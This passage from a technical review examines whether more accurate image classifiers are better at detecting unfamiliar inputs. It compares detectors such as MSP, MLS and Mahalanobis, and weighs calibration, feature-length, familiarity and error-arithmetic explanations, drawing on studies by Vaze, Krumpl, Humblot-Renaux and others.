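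The new recipe helped ARPL+CS much less than it helped the plain classifier. On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS gained 4.3 points over its published score, while MSP gained 13.8 over its own 100-epoch result. This may be because ARPL+CS and the better recipe both reduce overfitting, so combining them adds little. If so, the method had a real advantage in 2021, but techniques that need less compute could also provide it.

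Vaze and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger images with a ResNet-50, using ARPL without the confusing samples because training with them took too much computation. On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly ahead, with 79.3% against 78.7% on the Easy set and 74.0% against 72.8% on the Hard set. On a bird dataset with 100 known species, MLS led by 88.3% to 83.5% on the easier unknown species and by 79.3% to 75.5% on the harder ones. Vaze and colleagues call the overall difference negligible. That is fair for ImageNet but not for the birds, where the two classifiers had almost the same accuracy (86.2% and 85.9%) but their detection scores differed by four or five points.

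### How much the score contributed

The final baseline combines better training with a change of score from MSP to MLS. Across the six small datasets, its average AUROC was 15.6 points above the published MSP figures. Retraining alone accounts for 13.9 of these points, and MLS adds the other 1.7. The retrained MSP baseline is still 1.7 points behind the retrained ARPL+CS, so switching to MLS closes that gap.

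The gain from MLS was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, with six known classes, but only 0.3 on TinyImageNet, with 20. The gain on these benchmarks is therefore unlikely to come mainly from look-alike classes splitting the probability. Replacing MSP with MLS in the first TinyImageNet set-up raised AUROC by 0.7 points but lowered OSCR by the same amount, so MSP may be the better choice when wrong labels on known images matter too.

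In a 2022 ICML paper, Hendrycks and colleagues isolated the effect of the score at a larger scale. They compared several detectors on two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, using average AUROC over sets of noise, textures and scenes.

| Detector | ImageNet (%) | Places365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence branch | 76.9 | 31.1 |
| MSP | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| MLS | 87.2 | 85.8 |
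| KL matching | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| MLS with ODIN | 88.8 | 86.5 |

The confidence branch, an earlier method, trains an extra output to estimate how reliable the prediction is. It did far worse than chance on Places365. KL matching stores the typical pattern of probabilities for each predicted class and measures how far a new input's pattern is from the nearest stored one. It did better than MLS on ImageNet, but it needs additional images to build the patterns, so Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MLS as more convenient.

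The paper gives two different MLS scores for the images of random two-valued pixels, the test on which MSP appeared to beat MLS: 79% in the main results and 98% in the fuller appendix. MSP scores 89% in both. Only the 98% fits the reported MLS average of 87.2%, so MLS probably scored higher than MSP on this test as well.

Another test used classifiers that can give one picture several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". Softmax suits this task poorly because it makes the labels compete for probability. The known data were PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, and the unknowns were 20 other ImageNet classes, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. MLS reached an AUROC of 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and 90.3% on MS-COCO. The next best detector, local outlier factor, which compares how densely other examples surround an input and its neighbours, scored 68.4% and 70.2%.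 MSP, which required applying a softmax to the outputs, scored 19.6 points lower than MLS on MS-COCO.

These results support the claim that a simple score can beat more elaborate detectors. But switching from MSP to MLS improves detection without changing the classifier, so that improvement is not evidence that greater accuracy improves detection.

### Advantages that remained

OpenHybrid still outperformed the retrained MLS baseline on CIFAR-10, with 95.0% against 93.6%. Vaze and colleagues tried to retrain OpenHybrid with their own recipe, but their scores were well below the published ones. The original was trained for 10,000 epochs with 1,024 images per batch, compared with 600 epochs and 128 images for the baseline. The remaining lead may therefore reflect the method, the much longer training or both.

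The specialised methods kept more of their advantage on the OOD detection benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues applied MLS to well-trained networks from another research group and averaged its AUROC over six unknown datasets. They copied the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 known (%) | CIFAR-100 known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9 | 75.5 |
| ODIN | 91.1 | 77.4 |
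| Energy score | 91.9 | 79.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.3 | 84.1 |
| VOS | 94.1 | – |
| MLS, well-trained network | 95.1 | 80.8 |

The better-trained MLS baseline came first on CIFAR-10, ahead of VOS, which trains on artificial outliers. On CIFAR-100, it was still 3.3 points behind the Mahalanobis detector, a feature-based method that measures distances to the class averages and adjusts for how widely the features spread.

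The differences in the table reflect both the scoring method and the network, because MLS used a stronger network. The energy score is a smoothed version of MLS, as Xiong and colleagues note, so the two should perform similarly on the same network. Much of the gap between them, 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, probably comes from the network.

Outlier exposure, which uses extra training data, also kept a large advantage on random noise. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it detected noise with an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 78.9% for MLS on the well-trained network. MLS did better on house numbers (88.9% against 86.9%) and on CIFAR-10 images (83.2% against 75.7%), though OpenHybrid beat both methods on CIFAR-10, at 85.6%.

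## Why would a more accurate classifier be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the link between accuracy and detection. One is that accurate classifiers have more reliable confidence, so low confidence is a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. Another is that training strengthens a network's internal response to the classes it knows, and unfamiliar inputs stand out because they produce a weaker response. The third is that many detectors give low scores to images of known classes that the classifier mislabels, so a classifier with fewer mistakes gets a higher AUROC even if the scores for unfamiliar images don't change.

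### Calibration

Vaze and colleagues justify the link theoretically with calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the images to which it gives a top probability of p, it labels a share p correctly:

P(label is correct | top probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Most classifiers are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of the images with a certain appearance show a dog and 30% show a wolf, a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on these images, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. With unlimited data, a network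 that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that networks with lower test error are closer to this ideal. If so, more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and their low-confidence predictions should be better signs of a new class.

The last step has a gap, because calibration concerns only images from the training distribution, each of which has a correct label on the classifier's list. An image of an unlisted class has no correct label, so it affects neither the measure of calibration nor the training loss. A network could be perfectly calibrated on dogs and wolves and still classify every raccoon as a dog with 99% confidence.

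If a network is calibrated, its average confidence (the top predicted probability) on known images equals its accuracy on them. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, so does its average confidence on those images. This helps detection if confidence on unknown images rises less, but calibration doesn't determine whether it will.

A theorem about known images alone cannot guarantee that a detector will spot unfamiliar ones. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about the unknown inputs. Whatever score a detector uses, unknown inputs might score as high as known ones.

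Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, and AUROC measures ranking. A classifier that is 76% accurate and assigns 76% confidence to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish one image from another.

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether calibration predicts detection in practice. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and measured each network's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The rank correlation between this error and AUROC was −0.17, in the predicted direction but weak. The correlation came mostly from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. There was little or no correlation within the other large groups of recipes.

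The evidence is mixed, as a comparison of four networks with almost the same accuracy shows. The networks use training recipes from timm, a public library of image models, and each AUROC is an average over 21 detectors and eight sets of unknown images.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80.1 | 8.7 | 84.7 |
| A1h | 80.2 | 43.8 | 75.7 |
| C2 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 83.4 |
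| D | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |

A1 and A1h fit the explanation, since the worse-calibrated network of the two is also the worse detector. But C2 has five times D's calibration error and almost the same AUROC.

The table also gives reason to doubt that accurate networks are well calibrated, because networks with about 80% accuracy had calibration errors from 3% to 44%. The most accurate of the 56 networks, at 80.9%, had the second-largest calibration error, 41.3%. Its recipe, TorchVision 2, includes label smoothing, which means that a network no longer minimizes its loss by predicting the true probabilities. The best single TinyImageNet baseline of Vaze and colleagues also used label smoothing, so the calibration argument doesn't cover one of the main examples it was meant to explain.

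### Longer features for known classes

In an appendix, Vaze and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation based on the length of the feature vector. They trained their light network on six CIFAR-10 classes and removed the constant term from its final layer. The logit for class k is then wₖ · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the image's feature vector and wₖ is the list of weights for that class. For an image whose correct class is c, the cross-entropy loss is:

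L = −w_c · Φ(x) + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · Φ(x))

Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor. Whether this lowers the loss depends on whether the network's prediction is correct. The first class is the correct one in the following three-class example.

| Network's answer | Logits | Loss at half length | Loss | Loss at double length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
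| Right | (2, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | (0, 2, 0) | 1.55 | 2.24 | 4.04 |

Training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening the feature vectors of images that the network classifies correctly and shortening those of images it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues similarly found that known and unknown images had feature vectors of about the same length at the start of training, but those of known images then grew much more. This length also worked well as a detection score without any logits.

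They conclude that a stronger classifier pushes known images further from the origin of the feature space, while uncertain ones stay closer to it. The loss includes only known images, so extending this conclusion to unknown images assumes that the network will respond to a new class as it does to a difficult example of a known one. The CIFAR-10 measurements support this, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

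Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee longer features. Krumpl and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three more accurate versions. The first used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. The second used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. The third used TorchVision 2, which combines both with label smoothing and other techniques. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.6%, 78.6% and 80.9%, but the features became shorter at each step. Detection with MLS also got worse. On unknown nature photographs, its FPR95 rose from 31% to 58%, 71% and 78%.

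These results fit the idea that MLS depends on long features, since detection got worse as the features shrank. But they also show that higher accuracy does not always bring better detection. Accuracy and feature length may rise together under ordinary cross-entropy training, but other training methods can raise one while lowering the other.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Feature length is a single number, so it doesn't show what is missing from the network's response to an unfamiliar image. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors such as MLS work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and trains might learn to detect fur, ears and wheels. An object with few of these features gets a low logit for every class, so MLS can flag it even if the network has no concept of what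 it is.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average at one threshold, and images of new classes strongly activated about 6.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of everyday objects, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To identify the features that respond to the object, they blurred the objects in images of the known classes, left the backgrounds intact, and recorded which features changed.

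For the new-class image with the lowest maximum logit, the features' total contribution to that logit was 7.5 below the average for the class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall, or 83%. Across all 857 new-class images, these features explained almost all the variation in the score.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

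- **MLS should beat the Mahalanobis detector**, because MLS weights the features by their relevance to each class. It did so on all five of their tests, for example by 88.3% to 59.7% AUROC on CIFAR-10. This may apply mainly to held-out classes, since Mahalanobis did better than MLS on the CIFAR-100 OOD benchmark.
- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to chance.
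- **Training on extra classes should improve detection**, because the network learns more informative features. With 10 known CIFAR-100 classes and 10 new ones, adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The detector still used only the logits of the 10 known classes.

The last result is the most relevant to accuracy. Dietterich and Guyer expected the extra classes to improve classification too, but they report only the detection scores. If richer features improve both classification and detection, the two will rise together even though neither causes the other. Richer features could also help explain why, in Fort and colleagues' 2021 experiments, a vision transformer pretrained with labels detected unknown classes better than an equally accurate one pretrained without them.

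The hypothesis also implies that greater accuracy may not prevent some detection failures. A picture containing both a dog and an unknown animal activates all the dog features, so the network misses the unknown animal. The network can also mistake new classes for known ones that they closely resemble, and do so with high confidence, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Galil and colleagues found that accuracy predicted detection less well for the hardest unknown classes, as one would expect if those classes resemble known ones and share most of the features that the classifier uses.

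Later researchers have tried to add the missing signal. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss some anomalies whose features are truly new. Its method reduces these misses by measuring what the known features leave unexplained. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the network already contains some of the useful information. Under its "attenuation hypothesis", small weights in the final layer suppress features that don't help to separate the known classes but could help to identify an unknown one. Its detector compares the features before and after this weighting, and the paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods on several architectures. If the hypothesis is right, training for accuracy alone would not recover these features, because they don't help with classification.

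### The arithmetic of mistakes

The remaining explanation requires no change in the features. AUROC compares a random known image with a random unknown one. The classifier labels that known image correctly with probability a, its accuracy, and wrongly with probability 1 − a. Considering the two cases separately gives an exact formula:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect vs OOD)

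In the earlier AUROC example, three known images scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown images scored 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the classifier mislabelled the known image that scored 0.4. The two correctly labelled images scored higher than both unknowns, so their AUROC is 100%. The mislabelled image scored higher than only one unknown, so its AUROC is 50%. Accuracy is two-thirds, so the overall AUROC is ⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 50% = 83%, the same as before.

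If the two component AUROCs stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy raises the total by one hundredth of the gap between them. Krumpl and colleagues report the components for the detectors MSP, KNN and GRAM. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM compares patterns of activity at several layers with those seen in training. The last two columns apply the formula at two levels of accuracy. The components are averages over 56 networks and several kinds of unknown image, so they illustrate the calculation but don't describe any particular network.

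| Detector | Correct vs OOD (%) | Incorrect vs OOD (%) | Total at 60% accuracy (%) | Total at 76% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The AUROC of MSP rises by 3.7 points even though it gets no better at separating either group from the unknown images. Accuracy makes no difference for GRAM.

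The gap is large for MSP because MSP is also good at failure detection, which means spotting the classifier's mistakes. Its AUROC on that task was 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN and 50.0%, or chance, for GRAM. When a score is good at separating out mistakes, it will tend to group them with unknown images, so the overall result depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes.

By a rough calculation, this could explain more than half of the TinyImageNet improvement. Between the switch to MLS and the addition of learning-rate warm-up, Vaze and colleagues raised accuracy from 64.3% to 82.5% and AUROC from 69.6% to 78.4%. Suppose images the classifier mislabelled were indistinguishable from unknown ones throughout, with an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC for correctly labelled images would then have started at 80.5%, and the extra accuracy alone would have raised the total to 75.1%, which is 5.5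 of the 8.8 points gained. The share would be smaller if the detector separated mislabelled images from unknown ones better than chance.

Some of this improvement may also matter little in practice. Flagging a known image that the classifier has mislabelled prevents an error, but it lowers the detector's AUROC because known images are supposed to score high.

### Evidence from noisy labels

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) proposed this explanation in *A noisy elephant in the room*, after studying classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. Wrong labels are common because annotators make mistakes and automatic collection is unreliable. They are also useful in experiments because they lower accuracy without changing the training images or the architecture.

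Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 with different class definitions, and a collection of clothing photographs. Each dataset had one clean set of labels. Another six label sets had real annotation errors, with between 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, and 12 had artificial errors at the same rates. The researchers trained three architectures on each of the 22 label sets, with three random starts, and saved every network at two points in training, which produced 396 classifiers. They applied 20 post-hoc detectors to each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven sets of unknown images, including digits, textures, food and satellite photographs. The test labels were always clean.

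Even the mildest label noise, with 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, lowered the median detection AUROC across classifiers and detectors by more than five points. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance varied widely across detectors. It was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers of the network.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then computed AUROC separately for images the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. For MSP, the median AUROC on mislabelled images was about 50%, however accurate the classifier was, so MSP typically did no better than chance at separating known images that the classifier had got wrong from images of unfamiliar things. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60% on mislabelled images, and none of the others had a median above 55%. All four use distances or other statistics of the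 network's features, so feature-based detectors are a possible remedy.

Accuracy was nearly unrelated to how well detectors separated misclassified images from unknown ones, with a rank correlation below 0.2 for every detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy and detection are linked partly because detectors confuse these two groups. On an easy dataset the classifier makes few mistakes, so this confusion barely lowers the overall detection score. As mistakes become more common, the score falls. A more accurate classifier reduces the effect on the score, but the detector still confuses the remaining mistakes with unknown images.

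Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that accuracy alone does not determine detection. At the same rate of label errors, real and artificial noise led to similar accuracy but different detection scores. Errors spread evenly at random harmed detection most. They suggest that when errors are concentrated in particular classes or kinds of image, a network can learn to be less confident about those, whereas random errors make it less confident about everything. On networks trained with noisy labels, a standard recalibration method, which rescales the logits to fit clean validation labels, made MSP worse. This is further evidence against the calibration explanation.

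Label noise damages the features too. In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) found that the clusters of known classes in feature space became less compact and more mixed as the share of wrong CIFAR-10 labels increased. Methods designed to protect classification from label noise did not reliably protect detection. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average AUROC was 96.5% for one such method, VolMinNet, but only 68.7% for another, Co-teaching. Noisy labels thus change the component AUROCs as well as the number of mistakes, so experiments that use them don't isolate the effect of the arithmetic.

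### Why arithmetic is not enough

Krumpl and colleagues found that the AUROC on correctly labelled images and the AUROC on mislabelled ones both varied a great deal across networks, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between them. Networks that were better at separating correctly labelled images from unknown ones were usually better at separating mislabelled images from them too. The proportion of mistakes therefore can't explain everything, because if it did, each of these AUROCs would be the same for every network.

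Some of this agreement is expected because both components use the same unknown images, so both rise if a network gives those images lower scores. But that rise is a real improvement in detection, and the number of classification errors cannot produce it. Both components also followed the same curve as the total, rising with accuracy up to the level of the ordinary ResNet-50 and falling beyond it. Differences in the features are a more likely cause than differences in the error rate.

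The two studies also disagree about MSP's AUROC on images the classifier mislabelled. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found about 50%, while Krumpl and colleagues found 67.7%. This difference changes how much the arithmetic can explain. If AUROC on correctly labelled images is 90.7% in both cases, each point of accuracy would add about 0.41 points of AUROC using the first figure and 0.23 using the second.

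Label noise is probably a large part of the reason. In the first study, 324 of the 396 classifiers were trained on partly wrong labels, while all 56 in the second were trained on the standard ImageNet labels. In another experiment, with pretrained networks and photographs of birds and aircraft, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that more label noise moved the AUROC for separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones towards 50%. A network trained on contradictory labels tends to be less confident about known images, so the ones it gets wrong are harder to distinguish from unknown images.

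The studies also used different sets of unknown images, and the 50% figure is a median, mostly for small networks and images of 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the 67.7% figure is a mean for ResNet-50 networks on full-sized photographs. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of MSP. For the ordinary ResNet-50, all 21 detectors did significantly better than chance on mislabelled images, which shows that they detect more than the classifier's mistakes.

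Some training methods can remove the arithmetic effect. In networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, Krumpl and colleagues found that all the detectors performed about equally well on images the network classified correctly and images it misclassified. Reducing the number of mistakes in these networks therefore has almost no effect on AUROC, and any further improvement in detection has to come from the features or the score.

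## Does the link survive modern training recipes and larger models?

Developers now commonly use MixUp and CutMix to get the highest accuracy from an image classifier. Vaze and colleagues used neither when they retrained their baseline, so their 2022 results leave open whether detection keeps improving when the extra accuracy comes from such techniques. Krumpl and colleagues published a large test of this in January 2026. In their sample, detection improved as accuracy rose to the level of an ordinary network, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

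### One architecture, 56 recipes

Earlier studies compared networks that differed in accuracy but also in architecture, size and sometimes training data. Krumpl and colleagues removed those other differences by using only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One was the ordinary baseline, with 76.2% accuracy. Fifteen were trained adversarially, 22 used some form of augmentation, and seven first learned their features by contrastive or similar pretraining, which compares altered copies of images. Ten used "improved" recipes that combine several techniques, and one kept its spatial filters at their random starting values.

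None of these networks had been tuned for detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested each one with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight sets of unknown images, ranging from close look-alikes of the known classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. They re-tuned the detectors that had adjustable settings, so that settings chosen for an older training recipe would not put a newer one at a disadvantage.

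The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04 over the whole range, 0.38 up to the baseline's accuracy, and −0.08 from the baseline upwards. Krumpl and colleagues describe the decline as slight. A selection of the networks shows the shape of the curve, with each AUROC averaged over all the detectors and unknown images.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strong attack | 54.6 | 70.6 |
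| Adversarial training, moderate attack | 70.5 | 86.0 |
| Adversarial training code, attack switched off | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Adversarial training with the attack switched off is ordinary training, so the third row can represent an ordinary network. TorchVision 2 is five points more accurate than that network, but its AUROC is almost 15 points lower. The ten improved recipes average 79.7% accuracy and 81.7% AUROC, which puts their AUROC about seven points below the ordinary network's. That drop is large given that the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is only −0.08.

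### Why the correlations look so small

The three correlations are small because Krumpl and colleagues calculated them over every combination of network, detector and unknown images. Most of the variation across these combinations is unrelated to the choice of network. For example, digits are easier to detect than look-alike classes, and some detectors are better than others. In their analysis, average differences between networks account for only 9.7% of the variation.

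Each network has only one accuracy value, so accuracy cannot explain more than this 9.7%. Even if accuracy predicted every network's average AUROC perfectly, the ordinary correlation in the pooled data could not exceed √0.097, or about 0.31. A pooled correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter.

Averaging the figures that Krumpl and colleagues list for each network over the detectors and unknown images first gives a rank correlation between accuracy and detection of about 0.7 among the 29 networks below the baseline and about −0.5 among the 26 above it. The correlation over all 56 networks is still close to zero because the rise and the fall cancel out. Detection therefore does rise and then fall as accuracy increases, and both trends are stronger than the published correlations suggest.

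### The rising side

Of the 29 networks below the baseline, 15 were adversarially trained. Among those 15, accuracy and average AUROC have a rank correlation above 0.95. Among the other 14, the correlation is only about 0.3, which is too weak in so small a group to rule out chance.

The near-perfect correlation has the same weakness as the one Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets, because the 15 networks differ mainly in one respect, the strength of the attack used in training. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also narrows the gaps between logits, which could harm detection directly.

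Longer training provides a little evidence from outside this group. Three of the networks were trained with MoCo v3, a method that learns features from unlabelled images, for 100, 300 and 1,000 epochs. Their accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.8% and then 74.6%, and their AUROC rose from 84.1% to 85.3% and then 85.6%. Vaze and colleagues also got a gain from training longer, but theirs was much larger.

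Two other networks are far from the trend. One was trained only on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which removes most of the natural texture. It had 60.2% accuracy but an AUROC of 84.7%, five points higher than an adversarially trained network with 62.9% accuracy. The other, the network with random filters, had close to normal accuracy, at 74.9%, but an AUROC of only 79.8%.

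### What mixing does to the features

Where detection gets worse as accuracy rises, the higher accuracy is unlikely to be the cause. Eight networks had between 77.3% and 77.7% accuracy, yet their AUROC ranged from 79.0% for supervised contrastive learning to 89.7% for AugMix, so the training recipe distinguishes good detectors from poor ones at this level of accuracy. AutoAugment and AugMix were both more accurate than the ordinary network and slightly better at detection.

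Krumpl and colleagues propose that MixUp, CutMix and recipes like them compress the features. MixUp draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and blends two training images, xᵢ and xⱼ, together with their labels:

mixed image = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

mixed label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

For a blend of 80% dog and 20% wolf, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the wolf logit by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With an unmixed label, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Mixing therefore pushes the network less toward the large logits and long feature vectors that many detectors use as signs of a familiar image. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MixUp's effect on the maximum logit.

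To look for compression, Krumpl and colleagues compared the ordinary network with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. Besides the length of the features, they measured how widely the features spread, what share of them was close to zero, and how many directions they effectively used. The usual measure of the last of these is the participation ratio, where vᵢ is the variance of the features along the i-th principal direction:

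participation ratio = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²

The ratio is 10 if the features vary equally in 10 directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one. MixUp reduced the spread of the features and the number of directions in which they varied, and CutMix reduced both slightly more. In TorchVision 2, the spread collapsed and the share of near-zero features rose more than a hundredfold.

The maximum logits also fell into a narrower range, with more overlap between known images and unknown nature photographs. ReAct's performance dropped the most. It caps high activations because unfamiliar images tend to produce more erratic activations in an ordinary network. Its FPR95 on these photographs rose from 17% on the ordinary network to 40% with MixUp, 59% with CutMix and 89% with TorchVision 2.

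Compression alone would not lower the AUROC. Dividing every logit by ten narrows their range but leaves the order of the images unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the order. For detection to get worse, known images must lose more of their score than unknown ones. The growing overlap shows that this happened in these networks, but it doesn't explain why. The feature measurements also cover only four networks, and Krumpl and colleagues did not test whether reversing the compression restores detection.

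RegMixup also supports the idea that unmixed labels matter. It adds blended images to the ordinary training loss instead of replacing the originals, so training still encourages large logits for clean images. The RegMixup network's accuracy was 76.7% and its AUROC 88.1%, within a point of the ordinary network. But the network from supervised contrastive learning had an AUROC as low as 79.0%, so mixing may not be the only cause of the fall. The feature measurements did not include that network.

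### The pairing of network and detector

Where the curve peaks may depend as much on the detectors as on accuracy. Researchers usually develop and test post-hoc detectors on the ordinary ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues found that several, including ReAct, SCALE and ASH, performed at or near their best on that network, and they suspect that these methods are too specialised to it. If so, a new training recipe can lower the average AUROC just by producing features unlike those the detectors were built for.

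Krumpl and colleagues measured such effects with a three-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC into parts due to the network, the detector, the type of unknown image and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Type of unknown image | 34.2 |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1 |
| Network alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| All other combinations | 17.4 |
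| Unexplained | 10.6 |

The share for the pairing covers cases where a detector does unusually well or badly on a particular network, given how good each is on average. It is larger than the network and detector shares combined, and it rises to about a third without the near-OOD images, which are hard for every detector.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on the detector. It rises steeply for confidence-based scores such as MSP and GEN, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, and only modestly for KNN and other distance-based scores. The curve then falls considerably for SCALE and ReAct, barely for GEN and GRAM, and not at all for KL matching. For GEN, greater accuracy helps up to the ordinary level and does little harm beyond it.

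Krumpl and colleagues report that, over the full range of accuracy, the correlation is weak or not statistically significant for each of the 21 detectors. There is therefore little sign that the average over detectors hides a strong link for MSP, the score that Galil and colleagues used. A moderate link for MSP is still possible, because each correlation pools four types of unknown image, which weakens it.

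A study of other architectures suggests the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared VGG-13, an older convolutional network, with a fine-tuned vision transformer. They described each trained network by its degree of neural collapse. In a collapsed network, each class's features lie close to their average, the class averages are evenly spaced, and the final layer's weights point in the same directions as those averages.

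For every pair of networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then measured how much the two differed in this geometry and how much they differed in their ranking of 22 detection scores. The two sets of differences had correlations between 0.37 and 0.70, or between 0.32 and 0.59 after the researchers controlled for performance on known images. They compared unknown images only with known images that the network had labelled correctly, so the number of classification errors could not produce the result directly. Which detector suits a network therefore depends on the network's features in ways that its performance on known images does not capture.

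Their findings also suggest that compact features do not always hurt detection. They cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved detection. Collapse means that each class clusters tightly relative to the distance between classes, whereas the compression in TorchVision 2 shrinks the features as a whole.

### MixUp in a controlled comparison

Krumpl and colleagues used public networks, whose training recipes often differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of MixUp by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it and averaging five runs. MixUp raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%. The table shows the average AUROC for six outside datasets and for four tests with held-out classes. The held-out-class tests used separately trained networks.

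| Score | Outside datasets, ordinary (%) | Outside datasets, MixUp (%) | Held-out classes, ordinary (%) | Held-out classes, MixUp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
| MLS | 94.4 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Energy score | 94.5 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 90.6 |

On the outside datasets, MixUp lowered AUROC by 6 to 11 points while accuracy rose slightly. AUROC fell most for the two scores that depend on the size of the logits, as the compression account predicts. Because little else changed, this is better evidence that mixing harms detection than the comparison of public networks is.

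In Wang and colleagues' results, however, all three scores rise slightly with MixUp on held-out classes, as does accuracy, even though they write that it worsens both tasks. If smaller logits were the whole problem, these classes should also have become harder to detect.

### A negative correlation between training methods

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and detection are positively related on small datasets but inversely related on large ones. Krumpl and colleagues cite this as an earlier sign that the link can reverse, but it is much weaker evidence than that because of what Wang and colleagues plotted.

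Krumpl and colleagues plot accuracy against AUROC, averaged over several detection scores, for four training methods: ordinary classification training, ARPL (which is based on reciprocal points), and outlier exposure with two different collections of outlier images. The inverse relation therefore holds across training methods, two of which explicitly teach the network how to respond to outliers. It doesn't show that more accurate ordinary classifiers are worse detectors, and the researchers themselves describe the set of models as narrow.

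Outlier exposure also performed very differently at the two scales. On the six outside datasets for CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of MLS from 94.4% to 98.6%. On ten larger tests, ordinary training scored highest at 82.7%, followed by ARPL at 80.3%. Outlier exposure reached 78.9% with pictures of scenes as the outliers and only 71.5% with a broad collection of web photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute its success on the small benchmarks largely to overlap between the training outliers and the unknown test images, which is hard to arrange for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. A single method moving from first place to last can change the sign of the slope across four methods, whatever the effect of accuracy.

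Even on small datasets, the positive relation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection is loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ARPL+CS network had an accuracy of 91.0%, over four points lower than the ordinary network, but its AUROC with MLS was slightly higher, at 95.1%.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

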